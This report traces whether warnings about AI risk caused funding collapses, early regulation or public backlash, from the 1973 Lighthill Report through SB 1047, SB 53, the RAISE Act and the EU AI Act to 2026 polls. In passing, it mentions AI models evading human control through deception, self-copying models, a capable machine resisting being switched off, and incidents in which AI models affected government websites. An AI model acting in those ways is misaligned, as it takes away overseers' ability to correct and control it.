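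The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divided AI into three parts. Lighthill respected advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and computer models of the brain. He attacked the work meant to connect the two, much of it on general-purpose robots. He found its aims hard to discern and its results even more disappointing than those of the other two. He called progress in speech recognition and machine translation "very disappointing", despite the large economic rewards for success. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must search multiply so fast that a more powerful computer hardly helps.

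The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser read. An overview published with the report says the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. A review in September 1982 led to the Alvey programme, which restored the funding.

Agar's archival study *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so he was not quite as independent as he looked. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs when Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. Agar traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill was still complaining that some people wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences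 at the expense of British industry.

Fear of dangerous machines does not appear among these motives, although Lighthill could easily have heard about it from Good, whom he listed among the people who had helped him. When he mentioned *Frankenstein*, he was explaining why scientists and the public enjoyed the idea of building robots. A small point on the other side is that Agar quotes an earlier historian who thought that AI at Edinburgh had attracted hostility from other departments, partly because of a "surfeit of publicity". But that hostility came from overworked colleagues who resented a favoured group.

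### How cold the 1970s were

In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding at around the same time, partly out of disappointment. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from about 2019 on the teaching site deeplearning.ai, describes disillusioned officials ending a speech-understanding programme that had involved several institutions. Another cause was the Mansfield Amendment, a law that required DARPA to pay for research tied to military missions. This would have hurt basic AI research even if every project had met its targets.

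The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this was a winter at all. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), he argues that AI grew steadily through the decade, with more organisations and larger conferences. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him, a few privileged laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had lost easy government money, and insiders there were the main source of the story of a deep freeze. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, likewise dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975, because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

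In the United States, the damage of the 1970s seems to have fallen mainly on particular laboratories and programmes, although people who expect hype to ruin the whole field often have that decade in mind. Britain came closer to a general winter, partly because a single council controlled so much of the money that one unfavourable report could do great harm.

### The winter that researchers saw coming

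The phrase "AI winter" dates from the AI boom of the 1980s. Early in the decade, companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists to one narrow task. The best known, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the American government funded military AI through its Strategic Computing Initiative.

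*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, on whether the AI boom could last. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, the Japanese would give up, every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", but he didn't think it was likely, even in a milder form.

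His colleague Roger Schank described how the money might disappear. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had little training. When the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and the government would listen. Schank considered the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and thought the general public's beliefs made no difference. He included himself among the people who had promised too much. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him that his goals were too hard, he had said he could reach them in ten years, but he had not reached them.

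John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted the last step of the chain. He considered four mistaken expectations customers might have, about what tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded, and whether finished systems made mistakes. In each case, he thought customers who learned the truth would carry on, provided some of the systems were useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies and steady or rising government support.

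The pessimists were right about government money. *AI winter*, an old copy of the Wikipedia article, dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran much of this software, to 1987. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. A 1990 Wall Street Journal headline, quoted in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, reported "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the industry. The Fifth Generation's original goals quietly disappeared during the 1990s. John McDermott was right that some of the systems were useful, but the money R1 saved did not protect the industry.

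Disappointment was again only part of the explanation. *AI Winter Sets In* points out that ordinary personal computers had become good enough to destroy much of the market for expensive Lisp machines. That competition could have ruined the business even if the machines had worked exactly as advertised.

The boom also shows that an AI winter can happen with little talk of superintelligence. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, published between 1971 and 1992. The trade in expert systems didn't depend on anyone believing that machines would soon outthink people, and the boom still ended in a collapse.

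Some of the public did fear computers at the time. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, told the panel that he had met a cross-section of the public at a seminar and found exaggerated fears alongside exaggerated hopes. People were afraid of surveillance, of losing their jobs, and of becoming cogs in a vast machine. He used the phrase "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of being replaced and out of work, not the later fear of extinction. He thought the fears were as strong as the hopes, and he urged researchers to address them without "crying 'chicken little.'" Meanwhile the Army, Navy and Air Force were all expanding their work on AI. The AI boom happened while people had these fears, and it ended for commercial and military reasons.

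Fear of dangerous AI did not cause any of the past funding cuts. This is useful evidence against the worry that warnings would scare funders away. But nobody as famous as Musk or Hawking was telling the world in 1973 or 1988 that AI might kill everyone, so the past cuts don't clearly show what such a warning would do.

### Investment after the warnings

The years since 2015 are a messy test of whether warnings cause an AI winter. In 2018, three years after OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge, venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups, over 70 per cent more than in 2017, according to PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights figures quoted in *AI Winter Sets In*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its AI laboratory DeepMind had cost it $570 million as of 2018, and it kept the laboratory running.

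In March 2023 an open letter signed by Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak spoke of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate pause in training more powerful AI systems. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 9 October 2026) notes that investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since then. OpenAI and Anthropic, another company that trains the most capable AI models, were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars.

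These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because one is a pledge, another is a year of venture capital, and the last is a loose total for several years. But investment clearly grew. Even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, is more than twenty times the venture total for 2018. A prediction in 2015 that warnings would soon frighten investors away would have been badly wrong.

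Atkinson, though, had made an exception for money spent on research into controlling AI. In 2015 the grants for such research from Musk and the Leverhulme Foundation came to one fortieth of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI. The comparison is complicated by Conn's view of OpenAI, since she listed the pledge among the year's achievements for safety research and expected the laboratory to work on safety problems. OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT, so money given for control can end up paying for capability. People who fear AI have more reason to complain about that than Atkinson has.

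Nearly the opposite of what he feared has happened since. Safety research has not displaced research that makes AI more capable, because spending on capability has increased enormously. When *AI Winter Sets In* reported complaints that one kind of AI research was draining funds from others, the critics blamed deep learning.

In Atkinson's defence, his argument was about legislators' fear of blame, and most of the new money comes from companies and investors, who worry about returns. Private investment is therefore an indirect test of his reasoning. A better test would compare how legislatures' funding for AI research and for the rest of computer science changed after the warnings. But he told the public that funding for AI could dry up, without limiting the prediction to public grants, and that broader prediction failed.

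### Warnings as advertising

Some critics now hold the opposite theory, that warnings attract money because they make the product sound powerful. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. He discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and who insisted that this was no marketing stunt. Serazio doesn't claim that the warnings are insincere. He replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it.

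The theory is more convincing for some speakers than for others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gains if investors believe his company's models are extraordinarily powerful. Hawking had nothing to sell, and the people who signed the 2023 letter were asking companies to stop building the product. But Serazio's argument is about the warnings' effect on investors, which the speakers' motives don't settle.

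His evidence for those effects is thin. He shows that the warnings of 2023 came before the investment, but so did ChatGPT, which investors could try for themselves. He reasons about what investors need to believe but cites none who say that talk of extinction persuaded them. His own research suggests that companies promote AI in other ways. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies' advertisements show AI writing a child's fan letter or organising a book club, and they don't mention extinction.

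Consumers may want to hear that AI is safe and investors that it is powerful, and companies may tell them both. But warnings about AI risk are awkward publicity even with investors, because a product that its makers may lose control of has a serious fault. Being dangerous also doesn't make a system useful, since it could do great damage and still be bad at routine tasks such as email.

Atkinson and Serazio could both be right about different audiences, if warnings frighten legislators and attract investors, but not about the same people at the same time. The advertising theory also adds a step that was missing from the disappointment version of the worry. If investors hear a warning as a promise of power, warnings raise expectations, which can then collapse. So a critic who calls the warnings marketing has more reason to fear that they will help cause a winter than someone who thinks investors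 ignore them.

The advertising theory may still exaggerate how much the warnings raise expectations. AI companies make their own promises, directly and in more attractive terms, and investors can watch the systems improve. Expectations would be very high today even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### Why growth doesn't settle it

Investment in AI rose despite the warnings, but that doesn't show they had no effect, since nobody knows how much investors would have spent without them. The warnings may have put off some cautious investors while capable products attracted many more.

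Growth is also weak evidence of what comes next. The AI industry was worth billions of dollars in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed and the same year the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending. Someone who judged the hype harmless from the industry's size would have been most confident just before funding fell. The record since 2015 therefore counts against Atkinson's view but is compatible with LeCun's.

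This makes the disappointment prediction hard to refute, so its supporters should accept a deadline. Most of the 2014 warnings gave no dates and so could not clearly fail, but Coxon's does give one. If AI in 2030 is far less capable than he expected, and investors who believed him have lost money, the disappointment prediction will have passed a real test. If AI is as powerful as he expected, his warning will not have been hype, and research funding will not be people's main concern.

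### What a winter would look like now

A single official body can no longer do what ALPAC or the Science Research Council did. *AI Winter Sets In* noted in about 2019 that AI research relied less than ever on government and institutional funding, and private funding has grown enormously since then. A winter would therefore probably begin in the financial markets. Investors would refuse to buy shares at the prices companies asked, and large technology companies would cut their spending on computing. Start-ups would fail, and researchers might again call their work something other than AI.

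The most likely cause of another AI winter is that customers don't pay enough to cover the costs. Serazio calls AI unfathomably expensive and its business model still speculative, and says it is using up technology companies' cash while helping to hold up the American economy. Revenue can be large and growing and still fall short of what investors paid for. A technical stall like the one LeCun and Ng expected in 2015 would make the shortfall worse, but a shortfall could happen even while the systems kept improving. If much cheaper models became good enough for most customers, the companies with the highest costs could fail, as the Lisp machine makers did.

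The article from deeplearning.ai listed three possible causes of an AI winter: earnings shortfalls at major AI companies, ethical lapses, and technical limits that critics might hold against the whole field. It did not list warnings about extinction. Ethical lapses could cause fear, but that fear would come from something a company had done.

A government order to stop training large models would differ from an AI winter, because researchers would still have willing funders and interested customers and would lack only permission. If investors leave on their own, some people will blame the warnings, because they were the most dramatic claims about AI during the boom. To show that the warnings were responsible, these critics would need to find investors who funded AI because they had heard it might kill everyone, and who withdrew when it turned out to be less powerful than the warnings had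 suggested.

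## Did warnings lead to early or excessive regulation?

A law can slow AI research even when investors are eager to fund it. People who oppose premature regulation worry that a badly aimed requirement will stay in force after the technology has changed. Complying also takes lawyers, audits and paperwork, which a large company can handle more easily than a start-up or a university department. Researchers can move somewhere with looser rules, and the place they leave then loses the research but still faces the danger.

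The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that requiring innovators to get approval from several regulators before releasing a new algorithm would delay promising technologies, including some that might reduce inequality. Wiblin interviewed Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Wiblin, Ball thinks early rules could target rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, limit models when they should regulate companies, and give enforcement to bodies that the AI industry comes to control.

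### Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars of technology call the general problem Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but hardly anyone had seen cars cause a traffic jam. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

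In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called a California bill premature and wanted lawmakers to wait until the potential for catastrophe was clearer. He would not necessarily be shocked if it became clearer soon, and lawmakers could then write a bill aimed at the most likely dangers. He also expected clearer evidence to prompt action by the federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California.

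Supporters of early rules point to the dangers of waiting. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied to arguments like Ball's in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). It conceded that nobody has statistics on a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, but argued that people can sometimes foresee one. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected to waiting until companies release a dangerous system, because someone could steal it from the laboratory or release it by accident before then. Its example was LLaMA, a language model that spread beyond the users Meta had intended.

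The law professor Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, its workings are opaque, it spreads across many industries, and its failures can cascade. Fast development makes early rules obsolete sooner, and the spread across industries makes late rules harder to impose.

So Collingridge's dilemma is the best argument for both sides, which disagree partly about the risk itself. If society can recover from the worst outcome, waiting for evidence is usually sensible, and lawmakers can learn from the damage, but they can't learn from human extinction. People who think extinction is a real possibility will accept some badly aimed rules to avoid it, while people who think it is science fiction will see only the harm the rules do.

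Collingridge also advised making decisions that people could correct later and keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect this advice. On this advice, a duty to publish a safety plan is a better early rule than a licensing system, because legislators can repeal it easily and learn from the plans in the meantime. But he also distrusted technologies that depend on a few very large, specialised and expensive installations, and the data centres that train the most capable AI fit that description fairly well.

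### The forecasts of 2016

In June 2016, Robert Atkinson, whose think tank had just given the "alarmists" its Luddite Award, turned from funding to regulation. In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) wrote that because critics were demonising AI so loudly, with Elon Musk's remark about the demon as an example, there was "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard its progress". He wanted lawmakers to follow an "innovation principle", which meant assuming that AI would be fundamentally good and dealing with risks if and when they arose.

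He listed five myths: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, spread bias, and perhaps exterminate the human race. On the last, he thought people would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich". His forecast is difficult to test because only the last is the kind of risk this report covers. A law on privacy or biased hiring software could slow AI, as he feared, even if Musk's warnings played no part in it.

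Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, and Roger Schank, who had told the 1984 panel about his own broken promises, advised Atkinson on the report. Atkinson asked for much more public money for AI research, including research on making AI safer and more transparent. He also argued that machines would stay under control because people would never build them unless they were largely safe. But people have often built things before they knew whether they were safe, which is the problem behind Collingridge's dilemma.

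AI researchers expressed a similar fear in the September 2016 AI100 report, whose panel included Brooks and Oren Etzioni. In *Guidelines for the Future*, the panel called pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation inevitable, given the profound changes AI can produce. It warned that misunderstanding of AI, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could fuel opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone, which would be "a tragic mistake". It thought that rules which held back new work, or drove it abroad, would backfire in much the same way.

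The panel called public opposition to useful technology a "tragic mistake." It criticized bad regulation separately and more mildly. It did not say scaremongering would be the main cause of new rules, since it expected pressure for them even without it.

The panel also had evidence about what kind of rule works. A study of privacy regulation in four European countries and the United States found that strict, detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement led companies to hire privacy staff and change their products. Privacy law is only an analogy for AI safety, but the panel was recommending a form of regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected AI to need "new or retooled laws"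 and objected to judging policy by how strict it was.

### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He wanted lawmakers to regulate early because "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He said regulators should be able to tell every company to pause and make sure its work was safe, because otherwise shareholders would ask why their company wasn't developing AI faster when its competitor was.

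KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* quotes Musk as predicting that once people understood AI they would be "extremely afraid", and adding, "As they should be." Atkinson had expected a prominent person to do something like this, and Musk was speaking to politicians, so the meeting is a useful test of Atkinson's theory.

Two of the governors took opposite sides of Collingridge's dilemma, though neither mentioned it. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican, told Musk he was surprised by the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, said he had thought about Musk's remarks more than anything else he heard that weekend. He repeated Musk's argument for acting before the problems appeared, and said that regulating later means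 "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". He wanted governors of both parties to work on possible solutions together.

The experts who responded to Musk were mostly hostile. Brooks suggested starting regulation with "the self-driving system on his Teslas", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, and said that the people giving such warnings didn't work in AI. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more worried about people needlessly stoking fear. The president of AAAI, Subbarao Kambhampati, complained that Musk's megaphone was "distorting the public debate", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three pointed to a rule that Musk's warnings had produced.

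In a New York Times article that September, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni (2017) wrote that if America slowed its progress, "nations like China will overtake us". He wanted lawmakers to regulate AI's effects, such as the safety of driverless cars, rather than the field itself. He thought Musk confused science with science fiction, yet he also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, which addressed part of Musk's fear. But one of the main problems Stuart Russell had raised was whether a capable machine would let people switch it off.

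Musk narrowed his request within weeks. On a call with Tesla's investors in August, he asked for government "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight. He wanted officials to understand what was going on before deciding on rules, and said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). The change was limited, because he had already told the governors that insight was the first step.

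Two years later, several states had formed task forces on AI, according to Fortune (2019). One in New York would report on data privacy, possible regulation and its effect on the technology industry, and one in Washington was concerned only with employment. Members of Congress had introduced eight bills about AI since November 2018, including the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have funded AI research. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, well after Hickenlooper had left the governor's office, and it addressed discrimination by automated systems that make decisions about people.

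Musk's speech therefore led to very little. The governors heard the most alarming version of the risk claim from one of the world's most famous businessmen, and seven years later their states were mostly legislating on other AI issues. A Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) report counted nearly 900 AI bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. They dealt with government and private use, studies, responsible use and labour.

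### The extinction statement and SB 1047

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT was released, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made such warnings harder to dismiss as the opinions of outsiders.

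Governments did respond this time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on the training of very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. His order mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that might evade human control through deception, which is part of the risk claim. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

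The clearest case of a warning leading to a bill is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models (the most capable ones). One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. The bill's supporters talked mainly about weapons of mass destruction and dangerous cyber capabilities, but the text also covered mass casualties from a model acting with little human oversight.

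Wiener's bill would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and cloud companies would have had to monitor customers who were training large models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No university was spending that much on a model, so the bill would not have directly regulated academic research.

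Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that SB 1047 would harm academic research. Professors and students rely on models that companies release for anyone to download and modify. If a company could be liable for what others did with its model, or had to be able to shut down every copy, it might stop releasing them. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the liability remained. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who are among the most prominent AI researchers, supported it.

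Li's argument is the strongest version of the fear that rules will hurt research, because it describes how a law aimed at a few companies could damage laboratories the law doesn't mention. But it was a prediction, and it was never tested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He raised two objections, neither of which implies that the danger is imaginary. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules to consider where people use a system.

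According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, other critics thought a fixed computing threshold would soon be out of date, because it could cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper and miss small models that were dangerous. They were at least partly right. Companies soon began to gain more from additional training after the initial run and from letting finished models reason for longer, so the size of the initial run became a worse guide to what a model could do. People who warned about premature rules had predicted this kind of mistake.

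### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to require it. Li, one of the most influential opponents of SB 1047, thus helped to shape its successor, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law requires large companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not include SB 1047's liability for critical harms or its shutdown requirement.

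New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of a very large disaster. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly dealt with uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

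| Measure | Harms in its text | Whom it binds | Size threshold | University research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Developers, and cloud providers that serve them | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Below the threshold in practice |
| AI Act, European Union (systemic-risk duties) | Weapons, major accidents, cyberattacks, loss of control | Companies that supply the models in the EU | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Exempt if a model serves only scientific research |
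| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Over 10²⁶ operations | Below the threshold in practice |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed in June 2025) | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Large developers | $100 million in total training costs | Exempt for accredited universities doing academic research |

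The warnings influenced all four measures, though not equally. The extinction statement's organisers were among the sponsors of SB 1047. SB 53, the direct successor to that earlier bill of Wiener's, refers to models that evade their developers' control. The European legislators mentioned loss of control and self-copying models when they explained systemic risk, but they were also reacting to a product that millions of people had begun to use. They would probably have written some duties even if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it is hard to say whether they would have written the same ones.

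The harm thresholds also combine loss of control with other dangers, such as a person deliberately using AI to make a biological weapon. Lawmakers can believe in that danger and think loss of control is science fiction, so not every rule about catastrophe is a response to warnings about superintelligence.

Republicans also proposed regulation. In Michigan, Republican Sarah Lightner introduced a bill in 2025 that would have required annual outside audits of major developers, which neither California nor New York was then asking for.

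In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The term "super intelligence" comes from the warnings about AI risk, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Most other AI laws come from concerns other than superintelligence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) separates frontier models from simpler programs that use past data to predict something about a person. Laws about these simpler programs come from worries such as unfair treatment. Built In, a technology news site, suggests that states may be responding to harm they have already seen, such as teenagers who killed themselves after talking to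 a chatbot, or a wrongful arrest after biased facial recognition.

*The State of State AI 2025*, a report from the privacy think tank FPF, found that states enacted about 9 per cent of the bills it tracked that year. Most of them concerned government use of AI or state investment and placed no direct duties on industry. Lawmakers were moving away from broad laws like Colorado's towards narrower disclosure rules.

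### The charge that companies want the rules

Atkinson had expected warnings to hurt AI companies along with everyone else, but in 2023 critics began to say that the companies were using warnings to hurt their rivals. Economists and lawyers call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear about human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to the United States Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, which is plausibly the sort of rule Ng meant. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, because a company that already has a licence benefits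 when it is hard for others to get one.

Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which does not fit the idea of a big-company conspiracy. This is a good answer for Hinton himself, but it doesn't clear the executives who signed the same statement. Ng could also accept that Hinton was sincere and still think that companies found his sincerity useful.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers and that the company had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

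Amodei was closer to right about the text of the law, which puts the heaviest duties on the company that asked for them and leaves small competitors alone. That would be unusual for regulatory capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are not allies of the people giving warnings, recommended similar rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which would cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. But Sacks had a point about the number of different state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that dramatically different state rules could create the patchwork that supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws feared. The Senate rejected that ban 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025.

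The companies' behaviour over SB 1047 is better evidence of what they wanted than their statements. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Altman had signed the extinction statement, but his company then opposed a bill sponsored by the statement's organisers. If he signed to obtain strict rules, he abandoned that plan when such rules were proposed, though he may have wanted a different kind of rule, such as federal licensing.

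Companies can also want rules for the reason Musk gave the governors in 2017. A company that spends time on safety while its competitors hurry may lose customers and investors, so it has a motive to ask for a law that slows everyone equally. The motive is self-interested, but the law would also make the industry safer if the danger is real. Whether such a law is regulatory capture depends on what it requires, and none of the laws in the table requires a licence.

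### Has regulation harmed research?

Critics of regulation can point to some losses for users in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release versions of its Llama models that handle images as well as text there, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Researchers in Europe could not download a tool that was available to their American colleagues. But the dispute was about whether Meta could train on Europeans' personal data, which is a matter of privacy law, and European privacy rules are older than the warnings of 2014.

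There is no comparable case for the rules that the warnings did help bring about. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, too recently to measure an effect on research. Its requirements are also modest, because leading companies were already publishing some of the same information voluntarily. These laws might still lead a company not to release a model or a researcher not to start a project, and outsiders would seldom find out.

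No government has adopted a pause, the strictest proposal. In November 2023 Atkinson told the United States Senate's AI forum that fearful predictions about jobs "fuel opposition to AI progress", and cited Musk's support for a six-month moratorium as a sign of panic among experts. The proposed six months had already passed by then, and no legislature had ordered companies to stop.

The fear of excessive regulation has probably affected the law more than the warnings have affected research. Opponents of SB 1047 persuaded the governor to veto it, and its successors were lighter partly because of their criticism. Ball opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53. According to Wiblin, Ball changed his mind because of the ability of the new "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball had said in advance that better evidence of danger would justify a law, and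 he supported one when he thought the evidence had improved.

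## Did warnings turn the public against AI?

Robert Atkinson warned in 2015 that doomsday talk might cause a backlash against AI. By 2026 many Americans disliked AI. According to TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'*, a Pew poll found that 17 per cent of people expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported by Futurism, 70 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, and about 64 per cent doubted that ordinary people would ever share in its economic benefits.

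Polls like these can't show where an opinion came from. If warnings about extinction caused the hostility, people must have heard them, believed them, come to dislike AI for that reason, and then acted on the dislike. Several studies have tested whether people believe the warnings. There is much less evidence on whether believing them makes people dislike AI, a step the complaint about the warnings depends on.

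### Who blames the warnings now

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said on a podcast that the backlash against AI had been "extremely hurtful". According to Futurism, he blamed "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, for spreading a negative story about it. Nvidia sells chips for AI data centres, so it would lose business if public hostility stopped companies from building the centres.

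Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, made a similar complaint to the San Francisco Standard in April. He described one extreme as promising that everyone would live in beachside homes and paint watercolours, and the other as "Doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said negative talk about AI does "have consequences". But he also blamed his own industry. TechRadar quotes him as saying that AI companies had made claims about "extreme things that are going to happen" that "haven't come to fruition".

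Lehane is a longtime political operative, and OpenAI was promoting its preferred policies in state legislatures that spring, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). He can't easily blame the public's fears on outsiders, because his own chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement about extinction. In September 2026 Altman also agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the industry should slow down, and he delayed OpenAI's sale of shares until 2027 over safety concerns.

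On 24 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers, their staff and other insiders in both parties wanted the heads of AI companies to stop talking and build their products safely. Curi argued that the executives' focus on "digital sentience and global catastrophe" was turning a difficult debate about regulation into a moral panic.

Only one of the four members of Congress whom Curi quotes clearly blames the warnings. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said the industry was out of touch with ordinary Americans and bad at selling them on AI's value. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that executives such as Altman wanted the world to accept some bad things in return for the benefits, so he was accusing them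 of too little caution. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wanted his party to campaign on data centres, the industry's political money, and protecting workers and children, so a backlash was useful to him ahead of November's congressional elections.

Officials in the Trump administration had nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei had met the president in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one told Curi. Anthropic replied that it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. Executives who took the advice to keep quiet would still have to disclose incidents like these, even though such news is also frightening.

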